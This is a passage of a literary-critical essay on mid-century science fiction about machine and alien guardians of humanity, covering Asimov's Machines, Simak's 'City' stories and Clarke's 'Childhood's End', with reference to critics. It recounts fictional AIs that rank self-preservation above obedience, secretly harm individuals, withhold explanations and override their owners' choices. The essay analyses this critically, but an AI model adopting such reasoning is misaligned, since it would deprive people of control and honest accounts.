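The failures must therefore be deliberate, and they have weakened the Society's members. Rama Vrasayana lost his iodine plant after a more efficient one opened in the same city. He could have expected the Machine to warn him, but it did not, and he now works for his competitor at lower pay. Francisco Villafranca, the canal engineer, swore after a cave-in that the Machine had originally given him a different answer. Nobody believed him, but if Calvin is right, he was probably telling the truth. The company that owns the mercury mine is selling it, and the directors of World Steel are losing control.

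An ordinary robot could not take away Vrasayana's business, because that would harm him. Calvin explains that the Machines work for no single person, so their First Law has become "No Machine may harm humanity; or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm." Economic disruption harms humanity most, and its most likely cause would be the destruction of the Machines, so they put preserving themselves first. Replacing "a human being" with "humanity" has thus moved self-preservation from last place to first, above obedience and the safety of individuals, whom the Machines may hurt slightly to protect a greater number.

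The Machines also keep quiet about it. When Byerley's staff fed one of them the steel figures, it replied that the matter "admits of no explanation". Calvin infers that there is an explanation, but that hearing it would hurt people's pride and make them unhappy, which would be another harm.

### How much say people keep

Asimov's characters keep far more of their ordinary lives than Williamson's do. They run companies, smoke cigars, grumble about the neighbouring regions and build new cities in the tropics. They can even campaign against the Machines, at the risk of a worse job. But they have no say in humanity's future. Calvin admits that the Machines may find that people would be happier as farmers or in a rigid caste society, and would then steer them there without telling them. Asimov's people are contented partly because they do not know what they have lost, whereas Underhill knows exactly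 what he has lost because Williamson's humanoids politely explain themselves to everyone.

Calvin denies that humanity has lost anything, since it was always at the mercy of climate, war and economic forces it did not understand. The comparison is weak, because people who study droughts or recessions can hope to gain some control over them, whereas the Machines correct for any attempt to resist them. Her objection to Byerley's own remedy is stronger. He wants to outlaw the Society, remove its members from responsible posts and require an oath from anyone who applies for one. This would restrict civil liberties to some extent, and the Machines are gentler than that. It is also uncertain whether Byerley can represent humanity, since he is the politician in "Evidence" whom nobody can prove to be a man or a robot.

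In *Political Centralization in the Asimovian Canon* (2025), Reger reads the ending as comforting, and as an early sign of Asimov's liking for systems that make people cooperate even against their inclinations. Asimov's later opinions fit this reading. In a 1987 editorial that Reger quotes, Asimov expects to be governed by either a distant bureaucrat or the neighbourhood bully, and prefers the bureaucrat.

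Byerley's reaction supports reading the ending as a defeat. He sees that the Society was right to say people had lost control of their future, and he calls it horrible. Calvin has the last word, but her answer is tentative. She says, "Perhaps how wonderful!", and the fire in the room goes out as she finishes.

In *Robots and Empire* (1985), Asimov named the widened rule the Zeroth Law and showed how much harm it could permit. Two robots allow a plot to slowly make Earth uninhabitable because they expect it to push people to settle the galaxy. Reger treats their decision as a step towards a united galaxy, but it also makes Byerley's objection much stronger than the loss of an iodine plant did.

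Del Rey gives human beings back all the authority that Williamson and Asimov took away, but the result is no more reassuring. The couple in the laboratory can command robots before they know where they are, and the man wants his dinner. Senthree's people had elections, budgets, public quarrels and half a dozen new planets to settle, and they may now need his permission for all of it.

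## Simak's "City" stories, 1944–1973

Simak's "City" stories follow one family, the Websters, and their robot butler, Jenkins, for well over ten thousand years. In that time people abandon their cities, most give up their human bodies, and dogs, robots and ants take over the Earth. Each stage comes about because someone leaves, declines to act or hands something on, not because anyone conquers humanity.

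Simak came from a Wisconsin farm and edited small Midwestern newspapers before he joined the *Minneapolis Star* in 1939. He sold a few stories in the early 1930s, then gradually stopped writing fiction. Silverberg, in *Introduction to Clifford Simak's City* (1995), recounts that Campbell's arrival at *Astounding* brought him back, and that for some years readers underrated him because his style was so plain. The opening of "City" (May 1944), in which an old man sits in a lawn chair grumbling at an automatic mower, probably confirmed their opinion.

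### The emptied cities

"City" takes place in 1990. Atomic power, cheap family planes and hydroponics (growing crops without soil) have let almost everyone move to a country estate. A few politicians, businessmen and stubborn residents remain in town, along with farmers whom the hydroponics companies have ruined and who now squat in the empty houses. The mayor wants to burn the houses down. John Webster, who works for the city, knows the city is finished, but he objects to driving the farmers out and loses his job. He applies to the Bureau of Human Adjustment, which steers people whose jobs have vanished into new lives, mostly without their knowledge. The review site Science Fiction Ruminations highlights a piece of history mentioned there, a world committee's decision to introduce new technology as fast as possible rather than slowly enough for people to get used to it.

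In "Huddling Place" (July 1944), a later Webster, Jerome, lives on the family estate. Robots do the work, and a machine projects his image anywhere in the world, so he has no need to travel. He finds it hard even to see his son off to Mars. Then he learns that Juwain, a Martian philosopher and an old friend, needs brain surgery that only he can perform. Jerome realizes that he has agoraphobia, a terror of leaving home, and that other people have it too. He forces himself to pack, but the robot Jenkins, certain that his master would not want to go to Mars, has already sent the ship away.

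Juwain dies before finishing his philosophy, which people later believe would have advanced humanity by a hundred thousand years in two generations. Jerome's fear and the tact of his butler, Jenkins, both contribute to the death. Like Williamson's humanoids, Jenkins means only to be kind, and he never learns the full extent of the damage he does here. SF Encyclopedia's *Simak, Clifford D* praises Jenkins as a character but describes his early behaviour as uncomfortably close to that of Stepin Fetchit, a Black film actor who played servile comic parts in the 1930s.

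### Speech for the dogs and carts for the ants

"Census" appeared in the September 1944 issue of *Astounding*. Richard Grant, a census taker for the world government, is resting by a spring in the woods when a small black dog says hello. The dog, Nathaniel, lives with Jerome's grandson, Bruce Webster, who has given dogs speech by surgery and grafting. Webster is also making lenses so that the dogs can read, and a robot named Oscar looks after them. Webster hopes that puppies will inherit the changes but says he won't be sure for another twenty years. Biologists had long rejected the idea that offspring can inherit the results of surgery, and Silverberg remarks that Simak and Campbell surely knew this.

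Bruce thinks dogs already had personality and intelligence and lacked only speech and hands. He wants a partner, not a successor, because humanity has always had to think alone and a second intelligent species could notice what people miss. So he tells Nathaniel to think dog thoughts and leave human ones alone. Bruce also feels some family guilt and is trying to make up for the new way of thinking that his grandfather let die.

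Grant carries Juwain's unfinished notes and is looking for someone who could complete them. He suspects that people with extraordinary minds, whom he calls mutants, have been growing up in the backwoods, out of reach of ordinary schooling and opinion. He finds one called Joe, who is a hundred and sixty-three years old and describes himself as barely adolescent. Years earlier, Joe had worked out that ants never progressed because they were always hungry and because hibernation erased what they learned each year. He put a heated glasshouse over an ant hill so that, with food and warmth, the ants could build on what they knew. He also left them a couple of tiny carts, which they took ten years to understand. They have since built chimneys and begun to smelt metal without his help, but he has not looked at them for almost fifteen years because they stopped amusing him.

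Joe is as clever as Grant had hoped, but he lacks the ordinary need for other people's approval, which Grant now sees has held the human race together. Appeals to future generations mean nothing to him. "When a man dies the race ends for him," he says. He reads Juwain's notes, sees the mistake in them and keeps it to himself. By the end of "Census", two humans have each raised another species, Bruce out of affection and with a plan, and Joe for fun.

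### Jupiter

"Desertion" (November 1944) has no Websters and does not mention the earlier stories. Kent Fowler runs a survey dome on Jupiter, where the pressure is fifteen thousand pounds per square inch and alkaline rain never stops. Humans can work outside only if a machine first converts them into Lopers, the toughest of the native animals. Fowler has sent out five men in this form, and none has returned. The converter's operator, Miss Stanley, is experienced, and the machine seems to be working properly. Fowler decides he cannot order a sixth man out, so he goes himself and takes his old dog, Towser.

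As Lopers, they find that the storm is a drifting purple mist and the lightning is beautiful. Towser's aches have gone, and he and Fowler can talk by telepathy. They begin to understand things no human brain had grasped, and Fowler wonders whether people have been the morons of the universe. The missing men were safe all along and did not want to come back. Towser does not want to go back either, because he says the people in the dome would turn him back into a dog, and Fowler replies that they would turn him back into a man.

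Fowler transcends his humanity but still has a body, since the Lopers are flesh. In exchange for being human, he gains both pleasure and knowledge. Simak gives the dog the same reward and has the dog speak first.

In "Paradise" (June 1946), Fowler takes human form again after five years as a Loper because he thinks other people have a right to hear about Jupiter. He cannot make them understand, since no words exist for what a Loper senses. Joe, however, has completed Juwain's philosophy, which is a way of sensing another person's point of view. A listener who uses it grasps what someone feels as well as what he says, and has to accept it as valid even if he disagrees. Joe and the other mutants are telepaths and have no use for the philosophy, and he lets the human race have it as a kind of joke. The philosophy, which people had mourned for generations as their lost chance of progress, now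 makes Fowler's message irresistible.

Tyler Webster, the chairman of the World Committee, sees that if Fowler speaks, people will go to Jupiter and humanity will end. The only way he can think of to stop Fowler is to kill him. But no human being has killed another for a hundred and twenty-five years, and Webster cannot bring himself to be the first. Sýkora (2021), in *Post-dog tales about human extinction*, calls this a victory for duty over consequences, because even the survival of the species does not justify one murder. He also notes that Simak has repeated the plot of "Huddling Place", in which the future depends on a single Webster who finds that he cannot act. The two cases differ morally, though, because Jerome is ashamed of the fear that holds him back, while Tyler's scruple is among the best things his civilization has achieved.

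Simak never shows people making their choice about Jupiter. When the next story opens, nearly all of them have been gone for centuries.

### The sealing of Geneva and the last humans

In "Hobbies" (November 1946), about five thousand people still live in Geneva, where robots look after them. They have nothing they need to do. Some paint or invent elaborate cocktails, and many have retired to tanks where they sleep and dream for long periods. Jon Webster, who is writing a book that nobody needs, visits the old family house and finds that the dogs have built a civilization around it. Every dog has a robot to serve as its hands. The dogs are teaching other animals to live together peacefully. Dogs have always been able to sense "cobblies", creatures from parallel worlds, and are now investigating them.

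Webster concludes that the dogs are following a path that humans overlooked, and he fears that they would abandon it if people came back and began to direct them. He returns to Geneva and seals the city with himself and everyone else inside, leaving the Earth to the dogs. Nobody asks the dogs whether they want it, and Webster does not consult the other people in the city, few of whom are awake.

"Aesop" (December 1947) takes place several thousand years later, when Jenkins is about seven thousand years old. The dogs live by Canons that forbid killing. Wolves and other carnivores eat at feeding stations, and the population has grown so large that the animals hope to settle the parallel worlds. A few humans had been outside Geneva when Webster closed it, and their descendants live among the animals. Nobody uses the word "human" any longer, and the animals call these people "websters", in lower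 case like the name of a species.

Jenkins has brought the websters up to be gentle, but a boy makes a bow and arrow without being taught and kills a bird. Soon afterwards a cobbly slips into the world and comes up against one of the websters. Jenkins decides that humans will always reinvent weapons and cannot share the Earth with the dogs. He takes the websters to one of the other worlds, where they can do as they like without endangering anyone else.

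Jenkins has served Websters all his life and does not hurt these people, but he exiles them from their own planet for what their descendants might do, so it is hard to say whether he is a benevolent heir. His evidence is also weak. Tyler Webster's contemporaries had given up killing, and Tyler let his species disappear to avoid one death. Jenkins has either forgotten this or does not count it as evidence.

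### The ants, and Jenkins alone

The eighth story appeared as "The Trouble with Ants" in January 1951 and became "The Simple Way" in the book. It takes place about ten thousand years after "Hobbies", according to Ewald's commentary on the story. Joe had broken the glass over his ant hill and kicked the hill apart, but the scattered ants did not start again from nothing. They are now putting up a building that is the size of a township and still growing. They plant flea-sized devices on animals to summon the animals' robots to work on the site. Nobody can communicate with the ants or find out what the building is for.

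Homer, the leader of the dogs, seeks advice from the wild robots, which humans abandoned and which are now building starships. Jenkins returns from the world where he took the websters, goes to Geneva and wakes Jon Webster, who tells him the "simple way" of the title, which is to poison the ants. The dogs have no chemistry, and nobody has deliberately killed anything, even a flea, for five thousand years. Jenkins decides not to teach them to kill, so the dogs will have to move to the cobbly worlds and leave this one to the ants.

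Ewald takes Webster's suggestion of poisoning the ants as proof that humans know only one solution to any conflict, and calls the dogs superior for simply moving out. Ewald adds that the dogs give up both property and revenge, which humans have usually fought for. But Webster shut himself away so that the dogs could have the Earth. He suggests poison as anyone with ants in the kitchen might, and does not seem to know that the Canons would forbid it. Kirkus Reviews (1952) read the ending as a forecast that the ants would annihilate the dogs. That is too strong, since the dogs have somewhere else to go, but they do lose their home to the ants, who never knew that the dogs had spared them.

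"Epilog" (1973) finishes Jenkins's story. The dogs left long ago, and Jenkins has stayed at Webster House with his memories. The ants' building covers the whole Earth except for a patch of meadow around the house, where his only companions are mice. One day he goes in through a crack in the building's wall and finds that the ants are gone. Ewald, in a commentary on "Epilog", describes the landscape they left, which is full of enormous ant hills, each with a sculpture of a kicking foot on top. The ants had apparently remembered Joe for thousands of years, but only for his kick, the worst thing he did to them.

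A starship lands, and Andrew, an old wild robot, gets out. He tells Jenkins that there are other inhabited worlds and work to do, and invites him to come. Jenkins, the butler who once assumed that a Webster could not want to leave home, is now the last of the household to find leaving difficult. He would rather stay, but he has nobody to serve in the house. He goes without managing to say goodbye, and he would weep if robots could.

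### Scholars who doubt that Man existed

Simak wrote the stories as separate magazine pieces, and for the book he added an "Editor's Preface" and a note before each tale. These additions present the eight stories as legends that dogs have told round the fire for longer than anyone can remember. Pups who hear them ask what Man is, or a city, or a war, and nobody has a definite answer. In the notes, dog scholars argue with one another, and most think that Man is a myth. Alan Brown, a reviewer whom Sýkora quotes, compares these scholars to historians of the Bible who try to separate fact from parable.

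Some of the dog scholars' reasoning is very funny. Mark Kelly points out in Black Gate's *Stories the Dogs Tell* that they assume dogs invented robots, because robots suit dogs so well. They dismiss space travel because they consider it common knowledge that stars are just lights hanging in the sky. The note on "Desertion" calls it probably the most rewarding of the eight tales and recommends reading it carefully.

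The book's framing notes change the story of the inheritance considerably. Readers of *Astounding* in the 1940s saw humanity depart, the dogs take over with their teachers' blessing, and the word "human" fall out of use in "Aesop". Only readers of the book learned that the dogs would keep the stories but stop believing that the people in them had existed. Jenkins could settle the scholars' argument, because he was there for nearly all of it, but they do not consult him in the notes. The notes also make the dogs less saintly than the tales do, since their scholars are vain, quarrelsome, and as sure as any human being that the world was arranged for their benefit.

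### Simak's reasons

Simak later said that he wrote the series "in a revulsion against mass killing and as a protest against war". He also called it wish fulfilment, the world as he thought it ought to be, and admitted that he was nostalgic for a world that had gone. He gave the dogs and robots the kindness he would have liked to find in his neighbours, and told Silverberg's readers that "they must be dogs or robots, because people were not that kind of folks."

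He said this many years later, when he knew how the series had turned out, and the first stories only partly support it. The 1944 version of "City" is about technology and unemployment. Science Fiction Ruminations compared the magazine text with the book and found that Simak added about a page in 1952, nearly all of it about atomic war. In the added passages, people recall lying awake in the 1950s and 1960s, listening for the bomb. War then became impossible because everyone had moved away, leaving no targets. Simak could hardly have written this in early 1944, when the atomic bomb was still a secret. The ban on killing first determines the plot in "Paradise", which *Astounding* printed ten months after Hiroshima.

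The revulsion may nevertheless go back to the beginning. Simak wrote "Desertion" first, in 1943. In Black Gate's *A World Gone to the Dogs*, Fletcher Vredenburgh credits Silverberg with the view that the story was a direct response to news of the Holocaust. The story contains no war or cruelty, so the connection would have to lie in its conclusion that a decent man might prefer not to be human. That conclusion fits what Simak said about his motives, but it could also have come from curiosity about how Jupiter might look to an animal that belonged there.

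### Publication, and what Campbell thought

Simak sent "Desertion" to *Astounding* in July 1943, and Campbell printed it sixteen months later. Simak wrote the three stories that precede it in the series afterwards, but they were printed first, between May and September 1944. The series became more popular in the magazine's monthly reader votes. "City" placed fourth in its issue, "Huddling Place" and "Census" second, and "Aesop" first, ahead of an instalment of a long-awaited serial by E. E. Smith, one of the magazine's most popular writers. "The Trouble with Ants" then appeared in *Fantastic Adventures*, a magazine that Silverberg calls mediocre.

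Gnome Press, a small specialist publisher, published *City* in May 1952 in an edition of five thousand copies. The jacket described it as a new novel, and the copyright page listed the original stories but omitted "Desertion". According to an online bibliography of Gnome Press, Simak's own newspaper reported in June that a working automatic lawnmower had just made the front page. Simak was embarrassed to have been only eight years ahead in imagining one. Reviewers mostly praised the book. Basil Davenport, in the *New York Times Book Review*, thought that together the stories had more depth than most science fiction. *City* won the International Fantasy Award in 1953, ahead of Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano*.

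After Campbell's death, which Sýkora misdates to 1977, the anthologist Harry Harrison asked the editor's old contributors for new stories in his memory. Simak felt that the eight tales were complete and was reluctant to reopen the series, but he wrote "Epilog" for Harrison's book in 1973. Ace Books added it to *City* in 1981. Later editions end either with the dogs about to leave or with Jenkins's departure.

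Sýkora proposes one explanation for both Campbell's long delay over "Desertion" and his rejection of the ant story. He thinks Campbell saw science fiction as an optimistic literature about what humanity would achieve, and so disliked stories in which people give up being human. On this view, Campbell at first turned "Desertion" down, and accepted it only after Simak had written three other stories to go before it. Sýkora also reads "Aesop" as a compromise, since it gives humans another world in which to start again. He presents this as a hypothesis that Simak's journals and Campbell's letters might confirm or refute.

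David Wixon, Simak's friend and literary executor, has used those journals and regards the delay as a mystery. He sees no reason to hold back "Desertion", which does not look like part of a series, unless somebody already knew it would lead to "Paradise". He wonders whether Simak or Campbell had a whole sequence in mind by then. Sýkora says Campbell refused the story, but he quotes Wixon as saying only that it was held for later publication. Adventures Fantastic's *Retro Hugos* also says Campbell held it, for over a year. An editor may hold a story for many reasons, including a shortage of space, so a delay is much weaker evidence of dislike than a refusal would be.

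Silverberg reports that Simak, asked years later about the ant story, remembered Campbell writing that he "thought we had enough of the series". Simak believed him, but other writers suspected that Campbell could not stand to see the Earth handed over to ants. Silverberg suggests that Campbell may instead have found the story too bleak and inconclusive to end a famous series. The reason Campbell gave may have been politeness, and the success of "Aesop" makes it a little surprising that he wanted no more. On the other hand, three years had passed since "Aesop", which had seemed to finish the series.

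What Campbell printed counts against Sýkora's hypothesis. He published seven of the eight stories, including "Desertion", in which a man refuses to be human again, "Paradise", in which nearly the whole species follows him, and "Aesop", in which a robot deports the remaining people for being dangerous. When he finally allowed a robot on the cover of *Astounding*, it was for a "City" story. He had also written about human extinction himself, with some enthusiasm, in the 1930s. The one story he certainly rejected fits the hypothesis poorly, because humanity has already left by the time it begins and the dogs surrender the Earth. Sýkora suggests in response that Simak's pessimism had by then spread beyond the human species and become too much for Campbell. That is possible, but it attributes to Campbell a different objection from the one Sýkora first proposed. On present evidence, Simak's recollection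 is the better explanation of the rejection, and nobody has explained the delay.

### How critics have read the book

For decades most critics treated Simak as a pastoral writer, a gentle man who missed the farms of his childhood. SF Encyclopedia still calls him the finest pastoral elegist in science fiction, though it adds that some superior civilization almost always supports his rural idylls. In *City* that support comes from atomic power and robots, which do the work serfs once did on country estates. Kelly finds the early stories parochial, because Simak seems to assume that everyone would like to live in the country and does not say whether the rest of the world got estates too.

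The pastoral label suits Simak's scenery better than his plot, in which people get the country life they wanted and, within a few generations, cannot leave the house. Science Fiction Ruminations connects the ruined farmers of "City" with Minnesota's tradition of radical politics, which defended small farmers and unions against big business. The site also notes that Simak admitted in interviews that he built his rural world out of nostalgia. Silverberg compares him with Robert Frost, whose poems about fences and snow hide a much colder view of life, and considers *City* a misanthropic book by a man everybody liked. Vredenburgh finds the book just as melancholy but also sees hope in it for a better world beyond Earth, where nobody could even understand what genocide was.

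Environmental critics have taken more interest in the book since about 2000. Sýkora summarizes Gerry Canavan, who places Simak with H. G. Wells and Vonnegut among the early writers of Anthropocene fiction. The Anthropocene is the proposed geological period in which human activity dominates the planet, and this fiction looks back on it from a time after humans have gone. Canavan pairs *City* with Vonnegut's *Galápagos* (1985), in which the last people evolve into small-brained animals that resemble sea lions. Other critics link Simak's fiction to the land ethic of the conservationist Aldo Leopold, who wanted people to extend moral concern to soil, water, plants and animals. The dogs' brotherhood of animals resembles this ethic in spirit but is nearly its opposite as ecology, because Leopold came to value wolves for keeping deer in check, while Simak's dogs feed the wolves artificial meat and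 then run out of room.

Sýkora's own reading is posthumanist in the sense that it questions whether there was ever a sharp line between humans and everything else. *City* offers plenty of material for this. Bruce Webster says that but for speech and hands "we might be dogs and dogs be men", and Fowler and Towser become equals as soon as they leave their old bodies. Sýkora thinks the title has misled people and that the book should have been called *Desertion*, since cities vanish from it almost at once. One critic described it as a set of stories that all take place in a city. The French edition is called *Demain les chiens* ("Tomorrow the Dogs"), and the German title means "When There Were Still People".

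Two parts of Sýkora's argument are less convincing. He calls the exodus a hedonistic suicide and connects it with the biochemist Ladislav Kováč's prediction that people's ever-growing appetite for pleasure will bring human evolution to an end. This describes the sleepers of Geneva well, but it fits Fowler less well. Fowler is at least as excited by what he can now understand as by how good he feels, and he gives up paradise for a time to tell other people about it. Sýkora also sets Simak against Aristotle's view that humans are social by nature, because Simak's people scatter as soon as technology lets them. But in "Census" Grant decides that the need for one another's approval had held humanity together. The stories support both Grant and Aristotle, because once people no longer have to live near each other, they lose Juwain's philosophy, then their common purpose and finally the Earth.

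## Clarke's novels of humanity leaving the body, 1948–1956

Simak's emigrants to Jupiter exchanged one kind of body for another. Clarke went further in two novels of the 1950s. In *Childhood's End* (1953), the last human children give up their bodies and join a mind that extends across the galaxy. In *The City and the Stars* (1956), people spend most of a billion years as patterns in a computer's memory. Both books have guardians who mean humanity well, but unlike Simak's dogs and robots, they never take humanity's place.

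### "Guardian Angel" and Campbell's refusals

In July 1946 Clarke wrote "Guardian Angel", which became the first part of *Childhood's End*. Enormous ships appear over the world's cities, and the aliens aboard, whom people call the Overlords, take charge of international affairs. They never show themselves, and their supervisor, Karellen, stays behind one-way glass when he meets Rikki Stormgren, the Secretary-General of the United Nations. Stormgren likes Karellen and wants to know what he looks like, so he smuggles in a device for seeing through the glass. The Overlords are hiding because they look like devils, with horns, leathery wings and barbed tails.

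Clarke took this idea partly from the devilish aliens in Campbell's own serial, *The Mightiest Machine*. Campbell rejected the story anyway, as did several other editors. The science fiction writer James Blish then revised it and gave it a new ending at the request of Clarke's agent, without Clarke's knowledge. *Guardian Angel*, a bibliography from Author Wars, lists the two magazines that printed the story in 1950. Mary Gnaedinger ran Blish's version in *Famous Fantastic Mysteries* in April, and John Carnell ran Clarke's original in the British magazine *New Worlds* that winter.

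Campbell's refusal of "Against the Fall of Night", the first version of *The City and the Stars*, is less well documented. Author Wars' *Against the Fall of Night (Complete Novel)* records only that the story appeared in the November 1948 issue of *Startling Stories*, a twenty-five-cent pulp. But Campbell had printed two of Clarke's stories in 1946, and his magazine paid better, so Clarke had good reason to try him first.

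The usual accounts do not quote Campbell's reasons for rejecting "Guardian Angel" or "Against the Fall of Night". His liking for human victories would explain the first rejection. "Rescue Party", which he printed in May 1946, ends with humans about to overtake the aliens who came to save them, whereas in "Guardian Angel" the aliens stay in charge. Yet other editors refused "Guardian Angel" too, so it may just have needed work. Samuelson (1973), in an article named after the novel *Childhood's End*, notes that Clarke later removed some poor repartee and a little of the melodrama, which any editor might have disliked. Campbell's liking for human victories is a poor explanation for the rejection of "Against the Fall of Night", because the aliens who supposedly defeated humanity in that story turn out never to have existed.

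By 1952 Clarke no longer needed magazine editors. His non-fiction book *The Exploration of Space* had done well, and he spent that year turning "Guardian Angel" into a novel. Ballantine Books bought it in New York in the spring of 1953, although he had written two endings and could not decide between them. He finished the last chapter in Atlanta while visiting Ian Macauley, a friend active in the civil rights movement. Their conversations may have influenced his decision to make the last man on Earth black. Ballantine published the book that August and sold all 210,000 copies of the first printing in two months.

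### The Overlords' Golden Age

Much like Asimov's Machines, the Overlords let people run their own affairs but hide the purpose of their rule. They insist on peace and forbid cruelty. According to LitCharts' study guide *Childhood's End*, they do not use violence against the few countries that defy them, and in one case they only block out the sun for thirty minutes. At a bullfight in Madrid, they enforce the ban on cruelty by making every spectator feel the bull's pain.

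A clergyman named Wainwright leads a movement for independence from the Overlords, and a more extreme group kidnaps Stormgren. Stormgren wonders whether he resembles an Indian who tolerated British rule and so helped to destroy his own culture. India became independent while Clarke was still trying to sell "Guardian Angel". Huntington (1974) observes in *The Unity of Childhood's End* that Stormgren seems wise but sometimes looks like a collaborator, while Wainwright, whom Clarke partly mocks, defends an independence that Clarke valued.

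Karellen waits fifty years before showing himself, then walks out of his ship with a human child on each arm. People are used to the Overlords by this time, and the shock soon passes. War, hunger and disease have gone. Reliable contraception and paternity tests have changed sexual customs, and cheap air travel lets people live where they like. In a passage quoted in Goodreads' *Childhood's End Quotes*, Clarke calls this the Golden Age and writes that people were, for a lifetime, as happy as any race can be, but he adds that gold is also the colour of autumn.

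Clarke gives this society one serious fault. It has stopped making anything new. It has plenty of performers but no outstanding new music, painting or books. Its scientists have also lost heart, because the Overlords probably know the answers already. *Clarke's Utopian Vision* quotes the novel's remark that the Overlords, in abolishing war and hunger, "had also abolished adventure". Karellen rules out the most obvious adventure when he tells humanity that it may have the planets one day, but that "the stars are not for Man". Cox-Strong (2024) calls this Golden Age a wasteland in the title of *Utopian Wasteland*, and recalls that Thomas More's word "utopia" combined "no place" with "happy place".

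Clarke's characters have fewer restrictions than the people in Williamson's "With Folded Hands". Nobody stops them from composing a symphony or climbing a mountain. Their trouble has two possible causes, which the novel does not clearly separate. LitCharts takes the moral to be that great art needs hardship. Samuelson also mentions people's sense of inferiority to the Overlords, and that may matter more. A comfortable society might still produce good physicists if the Overlords were not already so far ahead of them.

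Some artists and thinkers try to recover what they have lost by founding New Athens, an island colony, where they complain that the average person now watches three hours of television a day. A young couple, George and Jean Greggson, move there with their children, and Jean is dismayed to find that she will have a kitchen. She has always dialled a central service and waited five minutes for her dinner. Huntington thinks the joke mocks both people whom machines have made helpless and people who move to an island to play at being simple.

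Jan Rodricks, a young physicist, tries to leave Earth. At a party given by his brother-in-law, who owns a large library on psychic research, the guests consult a Ouija board, and Jan asks where the Overlords come from. The board spells out NGS 549672, a catalogue number he recognizes as that of a star forty light years away. The answer turns out to have come from Jean, another guest. Jan stows away on a supply ship inside a model of a whale. Because the ship travels close to the speed of light, the round trip will take him about four months, while at least eighty years pass on Earth.

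### The children and the Overmind

In New Athens, the Greggsons' son, Jeff, starts to dream of real planets under other suns. His baby sister shakes her rattle in the air without touching it. The change spreads to young children everywhere but does not affect adults. Karellen compares it to crystals forming around a first nucleus.

Karellen then tells the world why he came. The Overlords serve the Overmind, a bodiless, still-growing being that he believes is the sum of many races. It noticed that humanity was nearly ready to join it and sent the Overlords to prevent a nuclear war in the meantime. LitCharts compares the Overlords to parents keeping children off a highway. They also had to stop research into psychic powers, because people who mastered them too early might have damaged minds far beyond the Earth. This danger is the real reason for the ban on interstellar travel, and it applies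 only to humanity at its present stage.

The Overlords cannot join the Overmind. They are far more intelligent than humans and live much longer, but they lack whatever the children have. They have prepared five races for the change, counting humanity, and have studied it each time in the hope of learning how to follow. Samuelson calls Karellen the most human character in the book. Near the end, Karellen compares his people to a tribe on a dusty plain who can see distant mountains and know they will never climb them. He resolves that they will serve the Overmind without losing their souls.

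The parents get much less attention than the Overlords, but their part of the book is the most painful to read. The Overlords move the children to a continent of their own. No more children are born, and the remaining adults have nothing to do except grow old. Many kill themselves. The people of New Athens blow up their island with a nuclear bomb, and George and Jean stay and die in the explosion.

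Jan comes home to an empty planet and learns he is the last man alive. According to a reader's summary of *Childhood's End* by biblio-excerptise, there are about three hundred million children. They are naked and still look human, but they no longer behave as separate people. They have killed every other living thing around them. When they start changing the Moon's rotation for practice, the Overlords decide to leave and offer to take Jan along. He prefers to stay and describe the end for them by radio. A column of light rises into the sky, the ground turns transparent, and the children convert the whole Earth into energy for their journey. Karellen, already far away, salutes humanity and turns from the screen.

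Neither the Overlords nor the children fit the idea of a benevolent machine heir. The Overlords are benevolent and have the machines, but they inherit nothing. The children inherit without fighting anyone, after the Overmind's servants have saved the human race from killing itself. But they also destroy the animals, the plants and the planet, apparently without malice or any awareness that anyone might object, and they would have killed their parents too, had the parents still been alive.

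### Hope, horror and religion

*Childhood's End* opened with the notice "The opinions expressed in this book are not those of the author." Samuelson called it cryptic, and suggested that Clarke may have doubted whether science fiction readers would accept a choice between lonely reason and surrender to something like God. Clarke explained in a later foreword that he had promised people a future among the stars in *The Exploration of Space* and did not want anyone to think he had changed his mind. This fits the dates, but it accounts only for Karellen's ban on human space travel. Clarke was probably not disowning the children's powers, because he took the paranormal seriously when he wrote the novel and became a sceptic much later.

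Huntington finds a two-stage "myth of progress" in this and other novels by Clarke. People first improve their lives by reason and invention. Then a higher being changes them into something that no longer needs inventions, as also happens in Clarke's later *2001*. Engineering cannot bring about this change. It only shows that a species is fit to receive it, so Huntington compares the change to divine grace. He connects the novel's title with St Paul, who put away childish things when he became a man. The children who enter the Overmind likewise have no use for anything their parents made.

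Huntington considers *Childhood's End* Clarke's best novel because the Overlords connect its two stages. They rank above humans but below the Overmind, so readers see them first as masters and later as servants. Huntington concedes that the scheme is illogical, since it places humans below the Overlords but also makes them equals of the Overmind. He thinks the contradiction works as art, and that the Overmind preserves the human spirit even while destroying it.

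A hopeful reading of the ending depends on that last claim, and the novel gives little support for it. Jeff Greggson stops responding to his parents, and Clarke never describes the Overmind from the inside. Karellen, who supplies nearly all the information about it, admits that he is offering a theory. He is also the only source for the view that humanity had no better choice. Samuelson points out that the Overlords have often misled people by then, about both their appearance and their mission. The parents cannot check whether Karellen is now telling the truth.

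Early reviewers mostly admired the book. Basil Davenport, who had also praised *City*, placed Clarke with Stapledon, H. G. Wells and C. S. Lewis as a writer who used science fiction for philosophical ideas. Anthony Boucher and J. Francis McComas, who edited *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction*, thought it "an awkward and imperfect book" because the small episodes did not match the scale of the history. Stanford Law School's *BioSci Fi* (2013) describes returning to the book after remembering it fondly for some forty years. Walton (2012), in *Wow! Wait, What?*, reports feeling the same mixture of delight and bafflement as at age twelve.

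Others found *Childhood's End* disturbing. The Japanese novelist Yukio Mishima called it a masterpiece but said it left him with unpleasant and uncomfortable feelings. The Society for UAP Studies' *What the Devil?* treats the Overlords with suspicion from the start and questions whether a being who brings peace and plenty in the shape of the Devil can be as good as he seems. The plot partly answers this suspicion. The Overlords explain that the end of humanity was so great a shock that it echoed backwards through time, so humans remembered them in advance and pictured the Devil in the Overlords' shape. On this account, people feared that shape because they connected it with humanity's end, not because the Overlords were evil.

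Samuelson finds none of this convincing. He objects that the horned and winged Devil belongs to European folklore, not to all humanity, and that Clarke attributes psychic powers to the Overmind, then leaves aliens who do not understand the Overmind to explain it. He thinks this turns the book from speculation into a religious fable. In his reading, the Overmind resembles God, the children's change resembles both Nirvana and the Last Judgment, and the Overlords resemble fallen angels who carry out God's orders but may not share in the glory. He adds that reviewers outside science fiction valued this religious side of the book more than the Overlords' science.

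Samuelson also thinks that the novel almost forces readers to take sides. They can side with the Overlords, who keep their reason and individuality but cannot join the Overmind, or prefer to give up both for union with it. Huntington replies that Clarke offers no such choice, because in Clarke's scheme reason is the only way to reach what lies beyond it. Huntington is right about the characters, none of whom decides to join the Overmind. The children are too young to be asked, and the adults cannot go. But Samuelson is describing readers, who can still wish that Jeff had woken up and returned to ordinary life.

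### Diaspar, Lys and Vanamonde

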